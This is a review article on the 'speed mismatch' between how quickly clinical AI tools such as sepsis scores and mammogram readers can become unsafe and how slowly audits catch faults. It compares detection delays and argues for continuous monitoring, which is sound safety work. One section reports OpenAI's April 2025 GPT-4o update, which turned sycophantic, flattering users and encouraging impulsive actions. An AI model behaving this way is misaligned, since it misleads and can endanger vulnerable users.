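# The speed mismatch between clinical AI risks and human oversight: audit cycles, detection delay and continuous monitoring

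## Clinical AI tools and the ways hospitals check them

A clinical AI tool is software built on a trained model whose output informs or carries out patient care. Hospitals use these tools to read scans, write notes and estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, and some may also place orders. A tool that works well at first can become less safe when somebody updates the software or when the patients, machines and working habits around it change. Such a change can take effect within minutes or hours, but hospitals, vendors and regulators tend to review the tools over weeks, months or years, so patients could be harmed in between. How serious this risk is depends a good deal on the kind of tool and on how soon anyone can know that an output was wrong.

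### A sepsis score, from data feed to bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a tool that went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health in December 2022.

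COMPOSER tracks who is in the department through messages that the hospital's computers send whenever a patient arrives, moves or leaves. Once an hour it pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications, age, sex and other illnesses from the electronic record. A neural network turns these into a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the cases in the training set, the software marks the patient as indeterminate. Otherwise it writes the score, with the main factors behind it, into the patient's record. When the score is above a fixed threshold, an alert appears the next time a nurse opens the chart. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. Any of these answers silences the alert for that patient for 8 or 12 hours.

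A fault can occur at any link in this chain. If a laboratory renamed a test, for instance, the hourly feed might deliver a blank instead of a number, and the score would be wrong even though the network was working as before.

COMPOSER may well have saved lives. In its first five months, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model of earlier trends. But the study had no comparison group over the same months, and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the benefit is real, switching the tool off could also harm patients.

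The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the record-system company Epic, is far more common. It recalculates its prediction every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running version 2 as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still running version 1.

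### Thresholds, accuracy and labels

A risk score becomes an alert only once somebody chooses a threshold, and the usual measures of accuracy describe what happens at that threshold. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested version 2 of the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The score ran silently, so clinicians never saw it. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results at a threshold of 25 look like this:

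| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 25 | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Score stayed below 25 | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 20 of 33, or about 62% before rounding to whole patients. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 20 of 140, or about 14.5% before rounding. So a nurse who responds to every alert will see roughly six false alarms for each true one.

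Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms, and the right setting differs between health systems. Wong and colleagues validated version 2 at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. The threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Positive predictive value at that threshold ranged from 13% to 26% across the four systems.

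Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose sepsis became twice as frequent in the table above, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The tool would then flag about 41 true cases and 116 false ones, and positive predictive value would rise to 26%, even though the model had not improved. Anyone tracking this number over time therefore has to check whether a change comes from the tool or from the patient population.

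The table counts each hospital stay once. When Tuttle and colleagues instead assessed the score hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Clinicians see alerts as they occur, so the hourly figure is probably closer to their experience.

All of these measures need a label, which is the confirmed answer used to judge the tool's output for a case. The label delay is the time between the output and the label becoming available. For COMPOSER, Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if the patient had a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. The label therefore takes at least four days to complete, although the score predicts only four hours ahead.

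The delay is far longer in cancer screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google mammogram reader silently at 12 screening sites in London. The software finished its reading a median of 17.7 minutes after the scan. In the retrospective part of the study, the researchers followed women for 39 months to determine which of them had cancer, because a cancer that everyone misses may surface only at the next screening round three years later. Cancers caught at the screening visit can be confirmed much sooner, so the researchers used a three-month window for those.

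Labels are also not fully independent of the tool. The sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated for sepsis never counts as a case. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it helps produce the label that counts the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, though sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably after they adopted the new model.

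### Four kinds of tool, and who can change them

The sepsis models calculate a risk score from a patient's record. An image reader does much the same with a scan. Mia, a commercial mammogram reader from Kheiron, takes the four standard X-ray views of a woman's breasts and produces a value between 0 and 1. A value above the threshold means the woman should come back for more tests.

Text generators are harder to score. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, list the outputs of this newer generation: clinical narratives, ranked lists of possible diagnoses and long-term management plans. A note with nine correct sentences and one dangerously wrong one doesn't clearly fit any of the four cells in the table above. An agent also takes actions, such as ordering a test. Unless the hospital requires a sign-off, no clinician checks those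 actions for errors before they affect the patient.

A model is locked if its calculation stays the same until somebody installs a new version. Risk scores and image readers are often locked. COMPOSER is locked between updates. Its team wrote a change control plan under which accuracy below a set level triggers retraining, but that had not happened by the time of publication. Other models are retrained regularly or continuously on new patient data. This helps them keep up with changes in medicine, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases erodes what the model learned from old ones. Al-Horani and Tadesse give the example of an image reader that loses the ability to recognise rare tumours.

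Text generators and agents usually rest on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often comes from another company. If that company alters the model, the clinical tool can behave differently even when neither the hospital nor the tool's vendor has changed anything. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 radiology exam questions and repeated them several months later. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that difference may be ordinary randomness, since a language model can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't been altered.

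### Release, upstream change and drift

A fault is a change in how a tool behaves, or in how well it fits its setting, that raises the risk to patients. Faults have three main sources.

A release is a deliberate change to the tool itself, such as new model weights, a new threshold or an edited prompt. Epic's move from version 1 to version 2 of its sepsis model was a release, and mostly an improvement. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, version 2 was better at ranking patients with sepsis above patients without it. But it also had a new limitation, which was that it gave no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count was available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis while no reliable score was available. A hospital that looked only at the improvement in overall accuracy could easily overlook this limitation.

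An upstream change is a change in the systems that feed data to the tool. The clearest example comes from *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a retrospective study in which researchers ran Mia on three years of mammograms from a Scottish screening programme. During that period, the programme upgraded the software on four of its five X-ray units from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mia stayed the same. Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month on images from the old software, and between 24% and 39% on images from the new software. The first human reader's recall rate barely changed. The researchers found the cause in the technical data attached to the images and had to set a separate threshold for each software version. No patient was affected, because Mia was not used in these women's care.

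The conditions for this kind of fault are common. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen, 2025) covered 497 mammography systems in the UK and found two to seven versions of the workstation software in use for each model of machine. Testing before purchase may also miss the problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies of screening AI have used one site and one vendor's device.

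Still, many upstream changes do no damage. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* looked for shifts in hospital data after changes in laboratory testing. It found no shift at two hospitals that had switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which checks the blood for signs of heart damage. At another hospital, a change in how often staff ordered two other kinds of test did produce a shift.

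Drift is a change over time in a tool's input data, or in the relation between those data and the outcome. Guan and colleagues divide it into three types. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. A model trained on elderly patients now sees younger ones.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. An outbreak makes the disease more common, but sick patients look as they did before.
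- In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. A new guideline alters who counts as having the disease, so the same readings now go with a different answer.

In its pure form, concept shift leaves the inputs looking just as they did, which means that nobody can see it without labels.

Drift is often slow. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from its training period, a modest decline over most of a decade. But a policy change can cause drift overnight. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a hypothetical sepsis model that has learned that doctors order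 a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. If the hospital then decides to order lactate tests more often for everyone, an order becomes a weaker sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

A locked model can become faulty even if its code doesn't change. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first Epic model in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. A change in patients during the pandemic is one possible reason for the excess.

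The sources of a change in a tool's output can be hard to tell apart. When Kelly and colleagues started their London trial in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016, the Google tool flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice the rate of the first human reader. They reset the threshold after about two weeks. The patients may have changed in those seven years, and so may the equipment. In the team's older data, the tool had flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer X-ray model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

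### Periodic audit and continuous monitoring

Hospitals have two broad ways of catching such faults once a tool is in use: monitoring and auditing. de Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two in *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare*, a review of 72 guidance documents. The developer and the staff who run the tool monitor its behaviour for as long as it is in use. At intervals, an independent third party audits the quality of both the tool and the monitoring.

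In continuous monitoring, software measures the tool as cases arrive and raises an alarm according to a rule fixed in advance. This is fast, but the people who built or bought the tool usually choose what to measure and how bad things must get before the alarm goes off. An outside auditor can question those choices and ask whether anyone responded to the last alarm, but with yearly audits, a fault that began the week after the auditor's visit could remain for most of a year. The auditor also depends on records. The guidance that de Hond and colleagues reviewed calls for a log of each prediction, its input data and the model version behind it. Without such a log, nobody can work out afterwards when a fault began.

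Hospitals often combine continuous monitoring with periodic checks. At UC San Diego, a dashboard tracks the median of every input to COMPOSER against limits drawn from the training data, which is close to continuous monitoring. The team also recalculates sensitivity and positive predictive value biweekly. This second check is periodic, like an audit, but it isn't independent because the team does it itself. For radiology, *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends checking each image before it reaches the model and each output before a clinician sees it, continuously tracking performance across the whole patient population, and holding scheduled reviews.

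How often to check a tool is less settled. Some of the documents in de Hond and colleagues' review recommend more frequent monitoring for tools that pose more risk to patients. De Hond and colleagues found substantial guidance on preparing data and on building and validating models, but much less on what to do once a tool is in daily use.

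## What the speed mismatch is and how to measure it

The speed mismatch is the gap between how quickly a clinical AI tool can become unsafe and how slowly people find and correct the fault. The argument for closing it with continuous monitoring has four premises:

1. A tool, or the setting it works in, can change harmfully within hours.
2. Audits, incident reports and clinicians find such faults only after much harm.
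3. Automated monitoring would find them sooner.
4. Finding them sooner leads to sooner correction.

The argument depends on all four. If faults took years to develop, a yearly audit might catch them in time. If an alarm sounded on day 8 but nobody acted until day 60, the early warning would do little good.

### Who argues this, and on what evidence

Three papers from 2026 come close to this argument, but none sets it out step by step. They also deal mostly with slower changes than a fault that develops within hours.

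Al-Horani and Tadesse describe a "temporal mismatch" in which regulators often take years to draw up and revise rules, while developers build and release AI over months or even weeks. They recommend continuous monitoring partly because an unmonitored model can get worse without anyone noticing.

The other two papers are viewpoints in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, by Lee, Choi and colleagues, describes a "structural mismatch" between AI whose behaviour shifts after approval and rules written for products that stay the same. But they don't assume that tools learn from patients in real time. They use "continuous" oversight to mean checks that recur throughout a tool's life and whenever warning signs appear. They note that in many fields of medicine, confirmed outcomes arrive too late for anything faster.

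Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, also call the problem temporal. Hospitals and regulators designed incident reporting around distinct adverse events, so it works poorly when performance erodes gradually and no single case stands out. One of the paper's hypothetical examples involves a more sudden change, in which a vendor updates the model behind a hospital's note-writing assistant. The assistant could then perform worse for some patient groups before the hospital finds out.

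These papers argue more than they measure, and some of their premises have stronger evidence than others. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that a model's performance can decline even if the model is locked. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues, who found declining performance in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. But those combinations came from several fields, so a pathology department can't use the figure to predict how many of its own tools will decline. The figure also doesn't show that any model became unsafe within hours.

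There is less evidence that monitoring finds faults sooner in working hospitals. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only limited direct evidence on live monitoring after deployment. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues concluded that real-time monitoring of radiology AI is feasible, but they ran their study in silico (on computers), not in live care.

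A quick alarm also may not lead to a quick correction. Lee and colleagues want hospitals to be able to return to an earlier version of a tool when a fault persists, but they warn that links between the tool and the hospital's record system can complicate this. An abrupt return may also create new risks if clinicians have adapted to the newer version.

### The exposure window

Car makers face a similar problem on a much shorter timescale and have a formal test for it. The safety standard ISO 26262 requires a car's systems to detect a fault and reach a safe state before the fault can cause a dangerous event (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the standard to other connected devices and defines the time limit as the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a failure if no safety mechanism acted.

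A hospital could apply the same test. COMPOSER, the sepsis tool at UC San Diego, rescores each patient every hour, so a broken data feed could suppress an alert within the hour and delay treatment soon afterwards. A hospital that took 15 days to find and repair the feed would fail the test, as would one that took 66 days. A pass-or-fail result can't show that the slower hospital would have exposed far more patients.

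The exposure window captures the difference. It is the whole time from the start of a fault until the fault no longer affects patients:

exposure window = detection delay + analysis time + decision time + correction time

The detection delay runs from the start of the fault to the alarm or finding that reveals it. Staff then have to work out whether the problem is real and what caused it. Somebody with the authority to act has to choose a response, and the hospital or vendor has to carry it out. If the fault raises the error rate by a steady amount, the cost is:

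expected extra errors = cases per day × rise in error rate × days exposed

Suppose a tool handles 400 cases a day and a fault raises its error rate from 5% to 7%, adding 400 × 0.02 = 8 errors a day. An audit every 90 days would find the fault after 45 days on average. A continuous monitor might find it after 8 days, depending on how many cases it needs to distinguish the rise from chance. These numbers, like those in the table below, are invented for illustration.

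| | Detection | Analysis | Correction | Exposure window | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every 90 days | 45 days | 14 days | 7 days | 66 days | 528 |
| Monitor, same correction time | 8 days | none | 7 days | 15 days | 120 |
| Monitor, suspension on the day of the alarm | 8 days | none | none | 8 days | about 64 |

The example treats the decision as instant. It also favours the monitor, because it assumes that staff investigate after an audit but not after an alarm. Of the 408 errors the monitor prevents in the second row, 296 come from earlier detection and 112 from skipping the 14-day analysis. A real alarm would usually need some investigation too. If that investigation also took 14 days, the exposure window would be 29 days and the tool would make 232 extra errors, unless the hospital suspended it during the investigation. So how staff respond to an alarm can matter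 about as much as the monitor itself.

The formula leaves out the benefit that patients lose while the tool is off, sometimes because of a false alarm.

The audit figure assumes that faults start at random times, so the average delay is half the interval between audits. A fault that started the day after an audit would last about 111 days and cause nearly 900 extra errors. The figure also assumes that the next audit always finds the fault, which is optimistic. An auditor who reviewed 200 cases would expect about 10 errors from the healthy tool and 14 from the faulty one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each audit had only a 50% chance of finding the fault, the average detection delay would rise from 45 to 135 days, and the total number of extra errors would rise to 1,248.

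The formula counts errors, not injured patients. A clinician may notice a wrong output and ignore it, and some errors would do little harm even if nobody noticed them.

Medical laboratories already use a count of this kind to limit their risk. Blood analysers can go wrong, so staff regularly check them by testing control samples with known values. In *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories*, Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues (2025) planned these checks with the aim of keeping the largest expected number of unreliable results released between checks below one. For the best-performing tests, a laboratory can meet that target with 250 to 333 patient samples between checks.

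The hypothetical AI tool would need much closer monitoring to meet the same target. It makes one extra error in every 50 cases, so the hospital would have to stop the fault within about three hours. Monitoring is also easier for laboratories because they can test a control sample whenever they like, while a hospital may have to wait days or years for labels.

Laboratories have also tried replacing some periodic checks with continuous ones, but these can take longer to find a fault than a good daily check. In *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan*, Lukić and Ignjatović (2022) tested software at a small laboratory in Belgrade that recalculated the average of recent patient results each time a new one arrived. They simulated errors equal to the maximum allowed for each test. For potassium, the software needed a median of 8 or 9 results to detect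 the error, and the laboratory ran up to 50 potassium tests a day. When creatinine readings were too high, it needed a median of 86 results and sometimes as many as 360, but the laboratory never ran more than 120 creatinine tests a day. Lukić and Ignjatović replaced the end-of-day control check with the moving average for six of their ten tests and kept both methods for the other four.

### Three things called speed

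When people say that clinical AI moves fast, they may mean that a tool's behaviour changes quickly, that the change reaches patients quickly, or that harm appears quickly. Often only one or two of these are true.

A tool's behaviour can change from one case to the next or gradually over years, and the speed of the change affects how soon it can be detected. In the Scottish study of the mammogram reader Mia, new software on the X-ray units increased the share of women Mia would have recalled. By contrast, the performance of the sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 declined only modestly over most of a decade.

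How quickly the change reaches patients depends on how the hospital uses the tool. The change in Mia's behaviour affected no patients because the study used old images. If the screening programme had been acting on Mia's output, the change could have affected women the same day. A faulty tool that reads 400 scans a day also exposes 100 times as many patients each day as one that reads 4. A hospital can slow this exposure by introducing a new version on one ward at a time, or by requiring a clinician to check each output.

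Harm may take much longer to appear. An agent that orders the wrong dose of a drug could cause visible harm within hours, but a cancer that a screening tool misses may not surface for years. A hospital that relies on patient outcomes to judge its tools cannot detect a fault until the harm appears, and the fault can affect any number of patients in the meantime.

Al-Horani and Tadesse use "temporal mismatch" to mean law lagging behind technology, which is different from all of these. Even if a regulator updated its rules tomorrow, a hospital that followed them might still take 66 days to find and correct a fault. A hospital can also start checking its tools daily without waiting for a new law.

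The interval between reviews is a more direct cause of delay. Wong and Hsu (2026), in *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials*, argue that research ethics boards, which often review trials once a year, are too slow for AI whose risks can change between reviews. For the riskiest trials in children, they recommend a review every three or six months. They would also require the board to act within seven days of learning that an algorithm's accuracy had fallen by more than 10%. Such a scheme would limit both the detection delay and the response time.

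Outdated rules can still lengthen the exposure window if they slow correction. In the United States, a maker can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a predetermined change control plan, which lists the updates the maker may release without a new submission. Lee and colleagues point out that these plans suit changes the maker has foreseen but offer less structure for unexpected drift.

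### Slow, brief and hidden faults

The simple formula doesn't fit faults that grow gradually, which can also do a lot of damage in a busy tool. If a model steadily loses one percentage point of accuracy over a year, its error rate that year averages half a point above where it started. At 400 cases a day, that comes to 400 × 0.005 × 365 = 730 extra errors, more than the sudden fault caused under 90-day audits.

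But a very fast monitor would hardly help. After 8 days, the error rate would have risen by about 0.02 percentage points, and the tool would probably have made no extra errors. Checking and correcting it every three months would reduce the year's total to about 180 extra errors if the checks worked, which is doubtful because a rise of a quarter of a percentage point is hard to tell from chance. A tool that handles only 20 cases a day would make about 37 extra errors a year even without the quarterly checks, and an annual audit may well be enough if those errors are minor.

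A fault that lasts six hours would end before any audit begins. At 400 cases a day, spread evenly, it would affect about 100 cases. A two-point rise in the error rate would add only 2 errors, but a broken data feed could add 45 if it raised the rate from 5% to 50%. An auditor who tested the tool weeks later would find it working normally and could learn what had happened only from the logs.

The hospital's response shortens such a fault only if it takes less than six hours. The number of days in the formula should therefore be the fault's duration or the time the hospital takes to stop it, whichever is shorter. A monitor that needs 8 days wouldn't prevent any of the 45 errors.

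Laboratories deal with brief faults by holding results back. Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues describe a system in which the laboratory doesn't report patient results until the next control check has passed. A screening programme could probably do the same with its mammogram readings, since a delay of a few hours rarely matters. But a score that predicts sepsis only four hours ahead would be useless if staff held it back for six hours.

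Finding a brief fault after it has ended can still help. If the tool gave a patient a falsely low score and the doctor sent them home, that patient may remain in danger after the data feed recovers. Staff who learn of the fault the next day can review the 100 cases and call people back in. For those patients, the exposure window lasts until somebody corrects the original mistake.

Screening tools that miss cancers are the hardest case. The car makers' test could mislead here by treating the long wait before a missed cancer surfaces as time to find the fault, when the patient may lose the chance of early treatment long before then. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a fault caused one extra missed cancer every ten days. By the time the first affected woman completed a 39-month follow-up like the one in the London mammogram study, the fault would have caused roughly 120 missed cancers.

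Lee and colleagues suggest checking such tools in stages. In the short term, a hospital watches for changes in the input data, the model's uncertainty and how the tool fits into daily work. Later it reviews patient charts and uses substitute outcomes that are available before the definitive ones. It confirms the tool's accuracy once the definitive outcomes are in. The early checks can work well for some faults. For example, Mia's recall rate rose soon after the software upgrade, and the rise was visible without waiting for confirmed cancers. But early checks could miss a fault that made the tool overlook a particular kind of tumour while recalling about as many women as before.

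Counting only the new errors prevented understates the benefit of early detection in screening, because the hospital keeps the images. If it finds a fault after two months, radiologists can reread the affected mammograms and recall women whose cancers are still small. A sepsis team that finds a fault in its tool after two months can protect future patients, but it is far too late to treat the ones the tool missed.

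## How fast a clinical AI tool can become unsafe

The argument for continuous monitoring assumes that a clinical AI tool, or the setting it works in, can change harmfully within hours. Few documented cases support this by showing both a fast change and a risk to patients. For example, a software upgrade can alter a tool's output the same day without affecting anyone's care. A pandemic can overload nurses with alerts, but this can take weeks.

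### A sudden change in patients

The first COVID-19 wave changed the mix of hospital patients more abruptly than almost anything else in recent decades. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* analysed scores from the first Epic Sepsis Model between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020 in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. It aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

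| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Alerts per day rose by 43% from three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied more at smaller ones. Nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

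More alerts don't necessarily mean a less accurate model. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. If the number of daily alerts had stayed at its pre-pandemic level of 953, the share of patients with an alert would still have risen to 14%, because only 6,634 patients remained. The other 410 alerts a day could have been false alarms, or they could have come from patients who were very ill. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave went to intensive care or died. A model that gives such patients high scores may be working correctly, and its positive predictive value could even have improved. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the alert counts can't show whether the model got worse.

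Even accurate alerts can cause problems if they no longer fit the setting. Many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so a nurse who follows that routine for a patient with a virus may lose time that other patients need. The extra alerts therefore plausibly raised the risk to patients, although the study counted alerts rather than injuries.

This change was sudden by medical standards, but it took more than a week to appear. One week after the first case, there were slightly fewer alerts per day than before the pandemic. The total rose noticeably only in the second and third weeks.

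In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) did measure accuracy over the same period, using 90,581 chest X-ray studies that Massachusetts General Hospital carried out between July 2019 and June 2021. They trained a model to recognise nine findings on the first three months of data, used the next three months as a baseline, and then ran the model on the remaining 18 months. A language model extracted the labels from radiologists' reports.

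In mid-March 2020, the X-rays and their accompanying data shifted sharply away from the baseline and never returned. The model became less accurate at detecting an enlarged heart and stayed that way. Its accuracy for this diagnosis was within the normal range in 71% of the 30-day periods examined before the shift, but in only 5% of those after it. Yet the model became better at detecting lung opacity and slightly better at detecting pneumonia. The same change in patients can therefore make a tool less safe for one diagnosis and safer for another. Merkow and colleagues averaged over 30 days at a time, so we can't tell from their results whether the decline for enlarged hearts took a day or several weeks.

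### An upgrade to the equipment

The Scottish study of the mammogram reader Mia offers much better evidence of a fast change. The four X-ray units received new software at different times, and Mia's recall rate on each unit jumped when that unit was upgraded. A change in the women who came for screening would probably have affected all the units at once. The published rates are monthly, so they don't show exactly when in the month the change began. But Mia reads each woman's images separately, so its scores could have changed with the first images from the new software.

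The shift was large enough that Mia's maker had to set separate thresholds afterwards, 0.27 for images from the old software and 0.43 for images from the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13% of women and caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found. The upgrade didn't make the images noticeably harder for people to read. The first human reader's sensitivity was 85% before it and 88% after.

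The programme screened about 1,550 women a month. If every unit had received the upgrade and Mia's recall rate had risen by 20 percentage points, Mia would have flagged roughly 300 more women each month. Not all of them would have come back for tests, because human readers would also have read the images, and in the UK a third reader settles disagreements. Much of the burden might have been extra work for radiologists.

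The same kind of change could also cause missed cancers. The fifth X-ray unit, a mobile one, kept the old software throughout. If staff had applied the new threshold of 0.43 to images from that unit, Mia would have flagged too few women.

There is less evidence on how quickly changes to laboratory codes and record systems can make a tool unsafe. A renamed blood test could drop out of COMPOSER's data within the hour, but this is an inference from the tool's design, not a dated incident.

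### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published unusually precise dates for one faulty release of a foundation model, although it involved a general-purpose chatbot and not a clinical tool. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began updating its GPT-4o model for ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced negative emotions and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

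By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as they intended. Late that night they edited its standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took roughly three days and correction two, so users were exposed for about five days.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A doctor who used ChatGPT that weekend would have had no warning that its answers might be different.

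Clinical tools built on GPT-4o may have escaped the fault. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* paper, which tests language models on medical questions, states that the sycophancy never appeared in the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. OpenAI's account includes no measured harm to patients. Still, a company that can change a chatbot for all its users in two days could probably change the model behind a clinical tool just as quickly.

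### Clinical answers from different model versions

Studies of clinical tasks have found substantial differences between versions of the same model, but they usually compare dates months apart. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* tested GPT-4 on transcripts of calls with patients in a Chinese trial of heart scans. The model had to determine, for example, whether a patient had died, been admitted to hospital or had surgery. The researchers ran the test on three dates, using calls from one hospital, and compared GPT-4's answers with those of human specialists.

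| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement was almost the same in September 2023 and April 2025, but the model was making different mistakes. It wrongly answered "yes" much less often, but the share of true "yes" answers it missed rose from about 4% to 8%. A hospital that tracked only overall agreement could have overlooked this change. The task was paperwork for a trial, so these errors didn't affect treatment, but a similar change in a triage tool could.

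New versions are often better on average. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, gave GPT-4 the same 191 questions from the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and December 2024. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with multiple-choice options, and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 for the gain without options, which would mean that chance could easily explain it. This must be a mistake, because GPT-4 gave 26 more correct answers, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

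An improved version can still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study these "negative flips" and define their rate as:

negative flip rate = P(new version is wrong | old version was right)

They compared old and new versions of small, freely available language models on general tasks. In one set of short programming problems, the older models had solved 121 to 296 problems, and the updated models failed 17 to 40 of those. The UK exam results probably contain negative flips as well. For the multiple-choice questions, Baskaran and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027, which is what an exact test gives if 16 answers changed from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The negative flip rate would then be 5 out of 168, or 3%, even though the model had clearly improved. Some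 of the five could be random, since the researchers asked each question only once.

Randomness also complicates the results for treatment advice. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further away.

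A new model version can also fail because the surrounding software hasn't changed. *IatroBench* (2026) measured how much clinical information language models leave out. GPT-4o gave worse answers when questions were phrased as if from a layperson, while the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse when they were phrased as if from a physician, because some of those answers came back empty. In nearly every such case, the model had used up its limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) without producing an answer. A developer who put a newer model into an existing tool and kept the old limit could get blank answers from the first day. The samples were too small to show a trend across versions, but even a few blank answers would matter in a tool that doctors rely on.

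A new version may also apply a different standard to the same material. Outside medicine, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 research papers. Although both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, version 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and version 5.5 accepted 12%. Changes to the instructions and the surrounding software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. If a hospital used such a model to sort referrals into urgent and routine, the number of urgent cases could change drastically on the day it switched versions, and rewriting the instructions might not fix it.

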